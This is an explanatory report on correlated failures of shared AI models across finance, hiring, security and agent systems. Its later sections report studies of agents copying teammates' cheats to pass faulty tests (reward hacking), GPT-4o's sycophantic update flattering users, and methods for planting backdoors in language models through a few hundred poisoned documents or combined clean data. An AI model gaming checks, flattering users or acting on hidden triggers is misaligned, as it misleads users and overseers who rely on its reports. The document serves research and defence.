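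### What financial authorities have found

Sharing a type of model does not always make agents act alike. In May 2026 the European Central Bank (ECB) published simulations of investors deciding whether to withdraw their money from a fund. Investors driven by a simple trial-and-error algorithm all rushed to withdraw, which left them worse off. According to the ECB, each default they experienced during training lowered the value they placed on staying invested, while withdrawing always paid a small, certain amount. Investors driven by language models did not learn from payoffs in this way. They formed different beliefs about what would happen, which made them hard to predict but less likely to act together. This variation would lower r for trading decisions, but it would not prevent an outage or a bad update from affecting all the investors at once.

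The Financial Stability Board, which coordinates financial authorities from 24 countries and jurisdictions, warned in 2025 that reliance on a few pretrained models with similar features or training data may lead institutions to behave alike and so amplify market movements. The report, *Monitoring Adoption of Artificial Intelligence and Related Vulnerabilities in the Financial Sector*, found little evidence that this had yet affected markets, and said that financial institutions seemed to make only limited use of generative AI in critical work.

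The lack of evidence is only mildly reassuring, because hardly anyone was collecting it. The FSB received 28 replies to a survey of its members, and few of the authorities collected data on AI-linked correlations. Fewer than half collected data on AI once a year, and none more often. The board had no direct measure of how AI models interact in markets, so it suggested substitutes, such as counting the institutions that use each popular model. That count would give N for each model but not r.

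One early study, a 2024 working paper cited by the Financial Stability Board (FSB), found that trading volume, the variance of returns and the gap between buying and selling prices were associated with ChatGPT outages. This suggests that enough investors were using ChatGPT for its outages to show up in market data, though it doesn't show that they were making the same trades.

In 2026 the authorities' attention moved towards cyberattacks. AJ Bell's *Rapid AI advances raising financial stability risks* quotes a July report in which the Bank of England saw "a significant increase" in financial stability risks from cyber and operational weaknesses. In August Andrew Bailey, the Bank's governor and chair of the FSB, wrote to G20 finance ministers and central bank governors. According to the FSB's summary of the letter (FSB, 2026), he named frontier AI's effect on cyber risk as the most immediate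 concern and called for resilience among technology suppliers that many firms share. *Cyber risk from frontier AI poses 'most immediate concern'* (Martin, 2026) quotes his advice to prepare for "simultaneous disruption across multiple firms or shared technology dependencies".

These warnings cover more than shared models. An attacker with a capable AI system can break into a bank that uses no AI, and banks also share cloud services and payment networks. But in Bailey's scenario, many firms fail on the same day for the same reason, which is the case the variance formula describes.

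## How far different models make the same mistakes, and the effect on hiring

A bank or hospital that buys models from several developers lowers the correlation r in the variance formula only if those models fail in different cases. Hiring is the main example in research on this question. People usually apply to many employers, so a wrong rejection does limited harm unless the other employers make the same mistake.

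### How a more accurate algorithm can lead to worse hiring

Algorithmic monoculture is a state in which many decision-makers rely on the same or very similar models. It can lower the quality of hiring even when nothing unusual goes wrong. Kleinberg and Raghavan (2021), in *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare*, proved this for a market in which two firms each hire one person. Each firm can have its own staff rank the candidates or buy a ranking from a vendor. The vendor's ranking is more accurate, but if both firms buy it, they get the same one. The firms hire in random order, and each takes the highest-ranked candidate still available.

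An example with made-up numbers shows the effect. Ana and Ben are equally good candidates, and Carl is much weaker. Each firm's staff rank Carl first 20 percent of the time, second 30 percent and last 50 percent. The algorithm ranks him second or last, each 50 percent of the time, so it is more accurate than the staff. Both methods put Ana and Ben in random order. The table gives a firm's chance of hiring Carl.

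| The firm's own method | Rival uses its staff | Rival uses the algorithm |
|---|---|---|
| Staff | 24% | 27.5% |
| Algorithm | 10% | 25% |

Each firm does better with the algorithm whatever its rival does, so both adopt it. Each then hires Carl 25 percent of the time, compared with 24 percent if both had kept using their staff.

This happens because the firm that hires second has to take the algorithm's second choice, which is Carl half the time. When both firms use staff, the firm that goes first hires Carl 20 percent of the time. If it hires someone else, the other firm consults a separate ranking, in which Carl is above the remaining good candidate with probability 0.2 + 0.3/2, or 35 percent. The chance that either firm hires Carl is therefore 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.35, or 48 percent, compared with 50 percent when they share the algorithm.

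Kleinberg and Raghavan show that an algorithm with this effect exists for any level of staff accuracy, as long as the rankings meet two conditions. One is that the firm hiring second does better when its rival used a less accurate ranking, since that leaves better candidates behind. The other is

E[π₁ − π₂ | π₁ ≠ σ₁] > 0

where π and σ are independent rankings of equal accuracy, π₁ and π₂ are the values of the top two candidates in π, and σ₁ is the value of the top candidate in σ. In words, when two rankings disagree about who is best, the first choice in either one is still better on average than its second choice.

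The losses in their numerical examples are small. With three candidates, firms that share an algorithm get about 4 percent less value from their hires than they would by using staff. With three firms and four candidates, the average value per firm falls only from 0.552 to 0.551. If the algorithm is much more accurate than the staff, sharing it is better for everyone, and under one standard model of ranking errors, sharing has no effect at all. *Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture* (2026) concludes that monoculture does not seem to pose a grave risk to overall welfare in the markets it covers, though it leaves several other models for future work. The average quality of hires is therefore probably not the main worry, but particular applicants could lose much more.

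### Rejection by every employer

Systemic exclusion occurs when every decision-maker a person applies to rejects them. *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics* (Hedden and Raghavan, 2026) cites a case from a 2016 book by Cathy O'Neil. Kyle Behm was rejected from one job after another and eventually learned that all the firms used the same hiring algorithm, which had apparently marked him down because of a mental health condition.

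*The Algorithmic Leviathan* (Creel and Hellman, 2022) argues that a single arbitrary decision usually wrongs nobody. An employer who interviews only people with purple shoelaces is foolish, but applicants have no general right to a sensible employer. Those it rejects can apply elsewhere, where the manager will have different quirks.

If one algorithm replaces a thousand managers, its quirks can shut the same people out of much of a sector. When Creel and Hellman wrote, over a third of the hundred largest American companies already used the same screening product, HireVue. They argue that exclusion on this scale harms people's opportunities enough that it needs a justification. An accurate algorithm has at least a weak one, because it serves the employer's interests, but an arbitrary criterion lacks even that justification.

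Ordinary fairness tests can miss the problem, because an algorithm might select equal shares of men and women and still misjudge the same individuals at every firm. Creel and Hellman therefore want to make decisions less uniform, for example by adding some randomness, and think this matters more than removing every arbitrary criterion from each algorithm. Their case depends partly on how often separate systems reject the same people.

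### Shared data and shared models

Creel later helped to test this. Bommasani, Creel and colleagues (2022), in *Picking on the Same Person*, measured how often several systems all fail the same person, compared with what would happen if they failed independently:

H = (share of people whom every system fails) / (f₁ × f₂ × … × fₖ)

Here f₁ is the failure rate of system 1, and so on. If two systems each fail 10 percent of people and their failures are independent, we would expect both to fail the same 1 percent. If both actually fail the same 4 percent, H is 4. Dividing by the expected rate keeps H from being high just because the systems are inaccurate.

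The team first looked at shared data. Using records of German borrowers and American census respondents, they trained separate models for related tasks, such as predicting whether a person has a job and whether they have health insurance. They trained the models either all on the same people's records or each on different people from the same dataset. Models that shared records generally failed the same individuals more often, with some exceptions. Accuracy was almost the same in both arrangements, so a company that checked only accuracy would not have noticed the difference. In the census data, the overlap in failures was also much clearer for individuals than for racial groups, where H stayed close to 1.

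Sharing a foundation model had mixed effects on how much models' mistakes overlapped. In one experiment, models had to detect earrings and necklaces in photographs of celebrities. The researchers expected more overlap between models built on CLIP, which had learned from a huge collection of pictures and text, than between models trained from scratch, but found less. Their explanation is that the models trained from scratch had seen only celebrity photographs and picked up that collection's quirks, whereas CLIP's broader training made the models built on it less prone to this.

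The method of adaptation also mattered. Training only a small classifier on top of an unchanged CLIP led to more overlap in failures than fine-tuning the whole model. The same was true of RoBERTa on text, though the team could compare only groups, not individuals, because the tasks used different people's writing. But a method that changes less than 0.1 percent of RoBERTa's weights led to about as much overlap as fine-tuning them all, so the number of weights models share is a poor predictor of how much their failures overlap.

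### The same wrong answers

Employers can choose among large language models from many developers, so it matters whether those models make different mistakes. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) compared more than 350 models. They used 349 models' answers to 12,032 multiple-choice questions on a leaderboard run by Hugging Face, a site for sharing models, and 71 models' answers to 14,042 questions on Stanford's Helm leaderboard. They also had 20 models rate how well 60 résumés fitted 30 job descriptions.

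For the multiple-choice questions, the researchers compared two models' answers only when both were wrong, because two good models will agree on many correct answers. Each Helm question has three wrong options, so two models that erred at random would choose the same one a third of the time. On average, the models did so 60 percent of the time. On the Hugging Face questions, most of which have ten options, they agreed 42 percent of the time, compared with about 13 percent by chance. One pair on Helm, from Google and the company Writer, gave the same answer to 99.9 percent of the questions both got wrong, though the researchers knew of no public link between the two models.

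More accurate models had more similar errors. Kim and colleagues fitted an equation to the Helm results in which two models of average accuracy from different companies agree on 60 percent of their joint errors. If both models are one standard deviation more accurate, the equation gives

60.2 + 5.5 + 5.4 + 2.6 = 73.7 percent

Sharing a developer adds only 2.2 points, so a buyer who picks the two best models from rival developers may get less variety than one who picks two mediocre models from the same developer.

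Some of this pattern may come from the questions. The researchers point out that some wrong answers are closer to being right than others, and better models may give those more often. A mistake in the answer key would have a similar effect, since good models would all give the correct answer and the leaderboard would count it as a shared error. But neither explanation applies very well to the résumé ratings, where more accurate models also made more similar errors.

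### When models grade other models

Developers often use one model to grade another because human graders are slow and expensive. Similar errors in the two models distort these tests. In this part of their study, Kim and colleagues counted an answer as correct if it matched the grading model's own answer.

Suppose that on 100 questions the grader gets 80 right and the model under test gets 60 right. They are both right on 55 and both wrong on 15. If they choose the same wrong answer on 60 percent of those 15, the grader accepts 9 wrong answers. It also rejects the model's 5 right answers to questions the grader got wrong. The model's score is then 55 + 9 = 64, four points too high. If they chose the same wrong answer on only a third of the 15, the grader would accept 5 wrong answers and the score would be 60, which is correct.

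In the real data, graders overrated models that were less accurate than themselves and underrated models that were more accurate. The overrating was often greatest for less accurate models from the grader's own company. A developer could correct for these errors by checking a sample of grades against known answers for each pair of models.

### Twenty firms with different models

Kim and colleagues then simulated hiring. Each firm ranked the same 60 résumés for the same job and interviewed the top quarter. If 20 firms ranked people independently and at random, the chance that none of them interviewed a given applicant would be

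(1 − 0.25)²⁰ = 0.0032

or about 0.3 percent. When the firms used 20 different language models, about 20 percent of applicants got no interview anywhere. Twenty firms with a single model and identical rankings would leave out 75 percent, because they would all interview the same quarter. Different models therefore gave applicants a good deal more protection than one shared model, but far less than independent decisions would have.

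| How the 20 firms rank applicants | Applicants with no interview |
|---|---|
| Independently, at random | 0.3% |
| With different language models | about 20% |
| With one language model | 75% |

Twenty perfect recruiters would all pick the same quarter of applicants and reject the other 75 percent, so 0.3 percent should not be treated as the ideal. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that some applicants in the simulation were poor fits for the job. Others lost out because of shared errors, and the exclusion rate doesn't show how many there were of each.

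To measure errors in the résumé ratings, the team rated 450 of the 1,800 pairs by hand and compared the models' ratings with their own. For two models of average accuracy from different companies, the gaps between model and human ratings had a correlation of about 0.65. Some of that correlation could come from errors by the human raters. If a rater is too harsh on one résumé, every model that rates it correctly will seem to make the same mistake.

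### Forecasts and leaked answers

Forecasting avoids the problem of a disputed answer key because the event eventually happens or doesn't. Spiro (2026), in *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, gave GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro 568 yes-or-no questions from the forecasting site Metaculus and defined each error as

e = p − o

where p is the model's probability and o is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. The correlations between the three models' errors ranged from 0.74 to 0.82. Spiro cites a typical range of 0.1 to 0.3 for human forecasters. All three models also tended to overestimate the chance that something would happen.

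The events took place between 2019 and 2025, so some of the outcomes may have been in the models' training data. Spiro flagged 154 questions, or 27.1 percent, on which all three models were right and extremely confident. Removing these questions raised the average correlation from 0.77 to 0.78. The filter would miss questions whose answers were in the training data of only one or two models, but those questions would make the models' errors look less similar.

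A bigger difficulty is that forecasters can make the same error even when their forecasts were reasonable. If two people each give an event a 30 percent chance and it happens, both have an error of −0.7, although 30 percent may have been a sensible estimate. Some of the correlation in errors therefore comes from surprising events rather than flaws in the models.

The practical consequence for someone who averages the three forecasts is the same either way. By the usual formula, they reduce random error only as much as

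3 / (1 + 2 × 0.77) ≈ 1.2

independent forecasts would (Spiro's own figure is 1.3). Consulting three of these models was therefore not much better than consulting one. All three are now old, and the study can't show whether their successors are more alike or less.

### What post-training adds

A shared mistake is most troubling when it affects one group of people. In *Monocultural Biases*, Bone, Stephany and del Rio-Chanona (2026) tested ten open-weight models from ten developers, each before and after post-training. They gave each model a job vacancy and two applicants' profiles and asked which applicant to interview. They changed the name and graduation date on one profile to suggest a different race, sex or age, but kept the skills and work history the same. Each model made 121,600 choices, covering 76 occupations, ten pairs of applicants per occupation, eight versions of one profile in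 each pair, and 20 repetitions.

Bone and colleagues counted an applicant as excluded if at least nine of the ten models chose that person less than half the time. The models would exclude about 1 percent of applicants if each were equally likely to prefer either applicant and judged independently of the others, and about half if they always agreed.

| Exclusion rate | Before post-training | After post-training |
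|---|---|---|
| All applicants | 5.6% | 17.3% |
| Least excluded group | 2.9% | 12.2% |
| Most excluded group | 8.3% | 21.7% |

The gap in exclusion rates between the least and most excluded groups grew from 5.4 to 9.5 percentage points, while the most excluded group's rate fell from about 2.9 times that of the least excluded group to about 1.8 times. The number of extra people excluded depends on the gap in points, not the ratio.

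Age accounted for most of the difference. After post-training, the models excluded 20.1 percent of older applicants on average and 14.5 percent of younger ones. Post-training lowered older applicants' chance of an interview by 3.6 percentage points overall and disadvantaged them in eight of the ten models. IBM's Granite 4 treated the two age groups equally before post-training but penalized older applicants by 10 points afterward. Saved versions of the Olmo model suggest that this bias came from supervised fine-tuning, the same stage that most improved its ability to pick suitable applicants. Post-training had no similarly consistent effect by race or sex.

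### Agreement on merit and shared bias

Models may reject the same applicant because the applicant is less qualified or because the models share a bias. Bone and colleagues tried to separate these causes. They averaged each applicant's results over all eight versions of the profile, which removes the effect of names and dates, and measured how closely the models' averages agreed. Post-training raised the average correlation between models by 0.377. The researchers then measured how each model's choices changed when the profile no longer suggested a young white man. Post-training raised the correlation between models on these changes by only 0.092.

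Most of the rise in exclusion therefore came from agreement about something other than race, sex and age. Bone and colleagues think the models agreed on merit, and there is some support for this. How well an applicant's job titles, degree and skills matched the vacancy explained 16.5 percent of the variation in the models' choices after post-training, up from 9.3 percent before. Most of the variation is still unexplained, however. The models could also share a preference unrelated to the job, such as for certain job titles, and this method would count it with merit.

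The differences between groups are easier to interpret because the eight versions of a profile have the same qualifications, so merit can't explain why the models rejected the older versions more often. An employer could reasonably accept the agreement on qualifications and still want to remove the age penalty. Switching from one of these models to another would probably not be enough, because after post-training all ten penalized older applicants, by between 1.2 and 12.7 points.

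### How much human employers differ

Human recruiters are biased too, but their biases differ from firm to firm. For *Systemic Discrimination Among Large U.S. Employers* (2022), Kline, Rose and Walters sent more than 83,000 fictitious applications to 108 of the largest American employers. They assigned names and other details at random and recorded which applicants the employers contacted.

| Applicant characteristic | Average difference in contact rate | Standard deviation between firms |
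|---|---|---|
| Distinctively Black name | −2.1 points | 1.9 points |
| Age over 40 | −0.6 points | 1.1 points |
| Sex | close to zero | 2.7 points |

The 20% of firms that discriminated most by race accounted for nearly half of the contacts that Black applicants lost to discrimination. Some firms favoured men and others favoured women, so the average gender gap was close to zero. The penalty for older applicants varied between firms by more than its average size, so some firms probably preferred older applicants.

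A person who faces this kind of discrimination can still get a job at a less biased firm, and a regulator can concentrate on the worst offenders. Neither helps much if the same bias affects every firm's screening. The sizes of the age penalties in the two studies are not comparable, because Bone's models had to choose between two people, while a real employer can contact both or neither. But all ten post-trained models had a penalty in the same direction, whereas the human employers varied widely.

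### When the number of jobs is fixed

Economists have a strong reply to the worry about exclusion. If there are 500 jobs and 1,000 applicants, 500 people will go without a job whether or not the firms share an algorithm. Peng and Garg (2023) modeled such a market in *Monoculture in Matching Markets* and found that sharing an algorithm can even benefit applicants on average.

In their model an applicant has a true value v, which firms can estimate only with an error X. If all the firms share an algorithm, an applicant gets an offer when

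v + X > P

where P is the score that firms require. If each of m firms makes its own estimate, an applicant gets at least one offer when

v + max(X₁, X₂, …, Xₘ) > P′

When firms score applicants separately, each applicant has several chances of a lucky score, so firms have to set a higher bar, P′, to keep the number of hires the same. Under a shared algorithm, an applicant who clears the bar clears it at every firm and can choose a favourite, whereas one who is scored separately may get only one offer and have to take it.

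Firms do worse when they share an algorithm. Peng and Garg show that when many firms judge applicants separately, the market hires almost only the best applicants, provided very large errors are rare enough. With a shared algorithm, one unlucky score can keep a strong applicant out of every firm and let a weaker one in. The number of people without a job stays the same, but more of them were rejected by mistake. This seems to be the strongest remaining form of the objection to systemic exclusion.

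Kim and colleagues tested these predictions with language models, using 60 applicants and 30 firms with one job each. Applicants who got jobs were happiest with them when all the firms shared one model. Applying widely also made less difference with a shared model. Someone who applied to all 30 firms was about twice as likely to get a job as someone who applied to one, compared with about seven times as likely when firms ranked people at random. This could help applicants who don't have time for dozens of applications. But the firms made their best hires with the latest model from each AI company. These models had more similar errors than a random selection of models, but their greater accuracy outweighed this.

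### Where the reply applies

Hedden and Raghavan also defend monoculture with an example of three candidates and two jobs. With one shared ranking, there are six possible orders, and a given candidate gets no job in two of them. With two separate rankings, there are 36 possible combinations, and the same candidate gets no job in 12 of them. The chance of getting no job is one in three in both cases.

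Hedden and Raghavan find no general rule for groups either. If every available algorithm ranks one group or another last, a shared algorithm is certain to shut some group out, while a mixture may leave each group with some jobs. If no algorithm is that biased, a shared one can't shut out a whole group, but a mixture could still do so by chance. They say neither assumption is obviously more realistic. Bone's results point to another case that matters in practice, in which different algorithms share a milder bias against the same group. Mixing them would then do little for that group. Peng and Garg say their results do not address the spread of racial or socioeconomic bias.

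Hedden and Raghavan take the loss of information more seriously. They suggest combining several algorithms into one, for example by averaging their scores, which can work at least as well as letting each firm use a different algorithm. They are unsure whether this is practical. Combining would also help less with language models as similar as those in Spiro's study, because averaging removes only errors the models don't share.

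The number of jobs may not stay fixed. *Strategic Hiring under Algorithmic Monoculture* (2025) studies what happens when every firm interviews the people at the top of the same list. Several firms then compete for the same person, and some of their interviews are wasted. In the paper's model, results improve greatly if firms consider what their rivals will do instead of just following the ranking.

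The reply is also weaker outside hiring. A bank can often lend to everyone who meets its standard, so refusing one borrower does not free a loan for someone else. If three banks each wrongly refuse 10 percent of sound borrowers, all three would refuse 0.1 percent of those borrowers if their errors were independent, but 10 percent if they shared a model. The shared model therefore lowers a sound borrower's chance of getting a loan, with no matching gain for other applicants.

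### From simulations to real employers

Apart from the experiment by Kline and colleagues, all these results on hiring come from theory or simulation. In Kim's exclusion test, every firm had the same job description. Real employers want different things, and people apply for different jobs, which should reduce the overlap in rejections. The simulated firms also relied entirely on a model's ranking. A real recruiter may disagree with the shortlist, but that does not help applicants whose résumés the software has already removed.

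Bone's applicants were short synthetic profiles without the free text of a real résumé, and all the models had 35 billion weights or fewer. Commercial screening products may use larger models, and vendors can adjust them for each customer. Applicants also adapt, for instance by rewriting a résumé after several rejections. The number of employers that share a language model is hard to estimate because employers may not know which one they use.

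A field experiment could measure the effect directly. Researchers could send the same résumés to many employers, find out which screening product each one uses, and check whether firms with the same product reject the same people more often than firms with different products do. Kline and colleagues came close to this when they compared the outside companies that run employers' hiring websites. They found that discrimination varied little between these companies, and concluded that screening algorithms were unlikely to explain the differences between employers. But their study appeared five months before ChatGPT, and it compared groups of applicants, so it can't show whether the same individuals were rejected everywhere.

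## Attacks, faulty updates and outages that reach many users at once

Hiring software can turn the same person away everywhere even when no one attacks it and nothing breaks. Attacks and breakdowns were problems long before foundation models existed, as when spammers fooled filters and bad updates crashed computers. Sharing a model changes how many organisations one attack or mistake can reach.

### Inputs that mislead more than one model

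An adversarial input is one that someone has altered to make a model make a mistake. Spammers misspell words to get past filters, and changes too small for a person to notice can make an image classifier name the wrong object.

*Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues, 2019) traced the effect to patterns in the training data that predict the right answer well but are brittle and mean nothing to people. Suppose a faint texture is common in photographs of cats. A model that relies on the texture will do well on ordinary photographs but fail when someone alters the texture but not the cat. A second model trained on similar photographs has probably learned the same texture, so the same altered picture can mislead both.

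Some attacks work on one model but fail on others, and *Understanding Adversarial Transfer* (2025) offers a reason. Two networks can give the same output for every input but arrange their internal numbers differently. Any input that misleads one will then mislead the other, but a disturbance to the internal numbers that misleads one will usually fail on the other, where the same numbers mean something else. Misleading text can work on several models, whereas pictures designed to get round the safety training of one model that handles both pictures and text have not worked on others, presumably because each model converts pictures into internal numbers in its own way.

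A foundation model gives attackers a target that many products share. In *Attacking Attention of Foundation Models Disrupts Downstream Tasks*, Silva, Becattini and Seidenari (2025) altered pictures to confuse vision models such as CLIP, without targeting a particular task. The altered pictures disrupted five kinds of task: classifying images, captioning them, matching them with text, outlining objects and estimating distance. Anyone can download CLIP and study it, whereas a company that trains its own classifier can keep it private.

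Developers can harden a model against misleading inputs by including such inputs in its training, but this may do less to protect other models. *Defense That Attacks* (2025) compared a large collection of image models and found that inputs designed to mislead hardened models were more likely to mislead other models too, especially other hardened ones, than inputs designed for models that weren't hardened. Hardening seems to make models rely on more meaningful features, which different models tend to share. *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses* (2026) found that attacks also carry over between defences of the same family, and recommends that developers treat variety in weaknesses as a security goal.

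These laboratory attacks, mostly on images, suggest that a second model hardened in the same way is a poor backup. A check that uses no model, such as a rule that a person must approve large payments, is more likely to stop an attack that has fooled the first model. The attacks don't show that hardening does more harm than good.

### Poisoned training data

An attacker can mislead a spam filter that learns from users' reports by submitting false ones. Planting harmful examples in training data is called poisoning. Attackers often use it to create a backdoor, which is bad behaviour that appears only when the input contains a particular trigger, so ordinary tests don't reveal it. Foundation models learn from huge amounts of public web text that strangers can edit, and a backdoor in one model could reach any product that uses it.

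Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) found in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* that 250 poisoned documents can be enough to plant a backdoor in a language model. They trained 72 models with between 600 million and 13 billion weights, and included 100, 250 or 500 documents designed to make a model write gibberish after a certain phrase. A hundred documents did not work, but 250 worked at every size, although they supplied only 0.00016 percent of the largest model's training tokens. Earlier studies assumed that an attacker would control a fixed percentage of the data, such as 0.1 percent. In a training set of 260 billion tokens, that would take about 155,000 documents of 1,680 tokens each.

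Gibberish is fairly harmless, but the team also fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B to obey harmful requests that contained a trigger. Again, the number of poisoned examples mattered much more than their share of the training data. A real attacker would still have to get the documents past the developer's filters, and the experiments don't show whether 250 documents would be enough for the largest commercial models. In a further test, training on clean text slowly weakened a backdoor that made a model switch from English to German.

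Clean data can make a poisoning attack work if it closely resembles the poison. In *Homeopathic Learning*, Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026) trained a small model on lists of numbers written by a copy of the same model that had been told to answer in German. The lists contained no German, and every request for a list included the name Michael. After training on these lists alone, the model never answered in German. When the researchers added clean lists that other users had requested, the model answered in German 72 percent of the time when a prompt mentioned Michael, and never otherwise.

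Their explanation is that German could go with either the name or the task of writing lists in the poisoned examples, so training links it mainly to the task. That link has no visible effect in ordinary conversation. The clean lists involve the same task without German, so only the name can explain the difference. The same can happen with harmful traits. In an experiment with examples of reward hacking, adding clean answers raised the rate of misaligned replies from 6.7 to 15.7 percent when the trigger was present and left it unchanged under an ordinary prompt.

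The two studies are compatible, because Souly and colleagues continued training on general text, and Clarke and colleagues also found that unrelated data weakened the effect. But a company that checks each dataset separately could approve one that becomes harmful only when combined with another, so it should also test the finished model.

Sharing a base model increases exposure to poison hidden in lists of numbers, as in the experiments by Cloud and colleagues. Other versions of the effect, including one that used old names for birds, did not need a shared base model. All the language models in the study were small, with 8 billion weights or fewer.

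### The update that flattered users

In July 2024 a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers, by Microsoft's estimate, and airlines had to cancel thousands of flights. A faulty update to a language model can be harder to notice than a crash, because it may only change the tone and content of the model's answers, and users may like the change.

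OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT, on 24 and 25 April 2025. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. According to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, 500 million people used ChatGPT each week at the time, though not all of them will have used it during those few days.

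The update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial. One rewarded the model during training for answers that users had marked with a thumbs-up, and people sometimes prefer answers that agree with them. OpenAI believes the changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting flattery.

OpenAI's automated tests of the new version gave good results, but none of the tests required for a release measured flattery. A small group of users tried the new version and seemed to like it, while some expert testers said the model felt slightly off. OpenAI released it anyway because the users' response had been positive, and later called this the wrong decision.

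By Sunday 27 April the company could see something was wrong. That night it quickly reduced much of the harm by changing the system prompt, the standing instructions a model receives before each conversation. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. The flawed version was therefore in general use for about four days.

OpenAI promised to test for sycophancy before each release, to let concerns about behaviour block a launch even when metrics are good, and to offer some updates to volunteers first. Gradual release is a standard precaution for ordinary software, but it would have helped less here because the first users to try the update liked it.

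Errors in the software around a model are easier to detect. On 13 January 2026, a configuration error in a model update caused an average of 18 percent of requests to GitHub Copilot, a programming assistant, to fail. At the worst point, all requests failed. GitHub (2026) reports that the outage lasted 46 minutes and that engineers began repairs by undoing the change. Full recovery took another 35 minutes because OpenAI, one of Copilot's suppliers, was also having problems.

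### When the supplier's servers fail

A fault in one data centre can take down hundreds of unrelated websites that rent servers there. Foundation models extend this risk to work that people used to do without a network connection, such as writing a discharge summary.

Outages can also start outside the model itself. Late on 9 June 2025, a routine operating system update cut many of OpenAI's servers off from the network. At the worst point, OpenAI reports, about 35 percent of ChatGPT requests and 25 percent of requests from other companies' software through the API failed. The API took nearly 13 hours to recover fully and ChatGPT more than 15, partly because engineers had no emergency tool to restore the connections quickly. A hospital that used the API to write summaries could have lost about one in four at that point, without having changed anything itself.

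Products that offer several models are less disrupted when one of them fails. On 16 July 2026, a supplier's fault caused errors in GitHub Copilot for four and a half hours, but only for people using Claude Fable 5. According to GitHub's *Claude Fable 5 experiencing degraded performance* (2026), 1.4 percent of requests failed on average and 31 percent at the peak, and users could avoid the problem by choosing another model or letting Copilot choose. GitHub now reports suppliers' failures separately from failures of Copilot as a whole, because many features still work when one model is down.

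Switching is less useful if the alternatives fail too. On the morning of 3 September 2026 outages at ChatGPT, Claude and Grok, SpaceXAI's chatbot, overlapped. Walker (2026), in *Widespread AI outage underway*, called it unusual for all three to go down at once. The companies gave different explanations, which Xinhua's *Major U.S. AI platforms hit by near-simultaneous outages* (2026) collects:

| Company | Explanation | Duration |
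|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | A routing error | About 34 minutes, with more errors later |
| Anthropic | An infrastructure problem | Over by 9:16 a.m. Pacific Time |
| SpaceXAI | An outage at its computing centre in Memphis | About three and a half hours for some services |

SpaceXAI apologised to its "impacted compute partners", the companies that use its computing power, but did not name them. Anthropic may have been among them. Constantin (2026), in *SpaceX rented Colossus 1 to Anthropic*, had reported in June that Anthropic was paying $1.25 billion a month for one of SpaceX's data centres. Nobody has confirmed a connection, and CircleID's *ChatGPT, Claude and Grok Suffer Overlapping Service Outages* leaves open whether the outages overlapped by coincidence or because of a hidden shared dependency. A shared data centre would not explain OpenAI's routing error. Users who switch from a failed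 chatbot to a rival can also overload the rival, though none of the companies gave this as a reason.

A company that pays two suppliers in case one fails should therefore ask where each runs its models. It also needs a way to do urgent work without either supplier. For the hospital, that means having doctors who still have the time and training to write summaries themselves.

### Agents that copy one another's cheating

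AI agents can also fail together because they read one another's work. In *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems*, Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2025) distinguish this from monoculture collapse, in which agents that run on the same or similar models all fail on the same input, even if they don't communicate. In their hypothetical example, five fraud-detection agents fine-tuned from one base model all miss a new kind of fraud, and the system reports high confidence because the five agree.

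In conformity bias, one agent makes an error and others adopt it. Using the same model for all the agents probably makes this worse, since a message that misleads one copy is likely to mislead another in a similar situation.

*Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) measured how cheating spreads in 17 experiments with about 20,000 agents, counting each working session as one agent. The agents received programming problems in which one test was wrong, so a correct program could not pass. They were told not to use tricks to get past the tests and to report any task they could not complete. Working alone, 7 percent of agents cheated. In teams, agents could read a record of their teammates' programs, which an automatic check had marked as accepted or rejected. Of the agents that saw a teammate's cheat marked as accepted, 94 percent cheated, compared with 4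 percent when the record contained only honest work.

In a later experiment, Vaid put between zero and three accepted cheats in the record and tried three models from OpenAI:

| Model | No accepted cheats | One | Three |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 44% | 96% | 100% |
| GPT-4.1 | 9% | 86% | 94% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 17% | 58% | 68% |

Luna's high starting rate probably comes from a sentence in the instructions saying that the system accepts any code that passes the visible tests. In an earlier experiment, 30 of 68 Luna agents cheated when they read that sentence and had no teammate's work to copy. When agents had an empty record and the instructions left out the sentence, 4 of 68 cheated.

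Claude Opus 5.5 never copied the cheat and reported the faulty test in all 84 cases. This result may not hold elsewhere. Vaid cites work by Hu, Ghahremani and colleagues (2026) in which an earlier model, Claude Opus 4.7, copied teammates' cheats far more often than GPT-5.5 did.

Catching a cheat did not stop other agents from using it. An AI reviewer approved only one of 172 cheats, yet 34 percent of the agents that then saw a cheat in the record also cheated. Every correct program failed the faulty test, so agents could still learn from a rejected cheat how to pass it.

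To study larger groups, Vaid built 12 networks of 256 agents, all running Luna. Each agent saw the latest programs of six neighbours, without labels, and one planted agent cheated in every round. On the first problem, where honest agents gave no warnings, cheating rose from 11 to 30 percent over three rounds. Agents with at least one cheating neighbour cheated 44 percent of the time, while the rest cheated 2 percent of the time. Part of that gap may be due to conditions that made a whole group more likely to cheat, so the experiments with planted records are better evidence of copying. On a second problem, none of the 3,055 agents cheated, which suggests that the spread of cheating depends heavily on the task.

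Each of these networks used only one model. Adding agents that report the fault would probably break some of the chains and could bring the spread below the threshold that Nagaraj and Lee describe, but this would need testing.

Honest agents could also limit the damage if they posted warnings early. After a warning in the team chat, 20 percent of agents cheated if the record had no labels, but 82 percent did if the system had already accepted the cheat. In the networks, warnings held cheating to 12 percent after three rounds. Vaid recommends that systems accept code only after it passes hidden tests. Correcting the record later helps less. A note that an audit had reversed the acceptance cut copying from 96 to 68 percent.

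Agents that had seen a cheat accepted were more likely to cheat on their next task. On a new problem with an empty record, 70 percent of them cheated, compared with 32 percent of agents that had not seen one. The models' weights had not changed, and starting a new conversation removed most of the effect. When a fresh agent took over with only the previous agent's notes, the rate was 39 percent.

### When one repair reaches everyone

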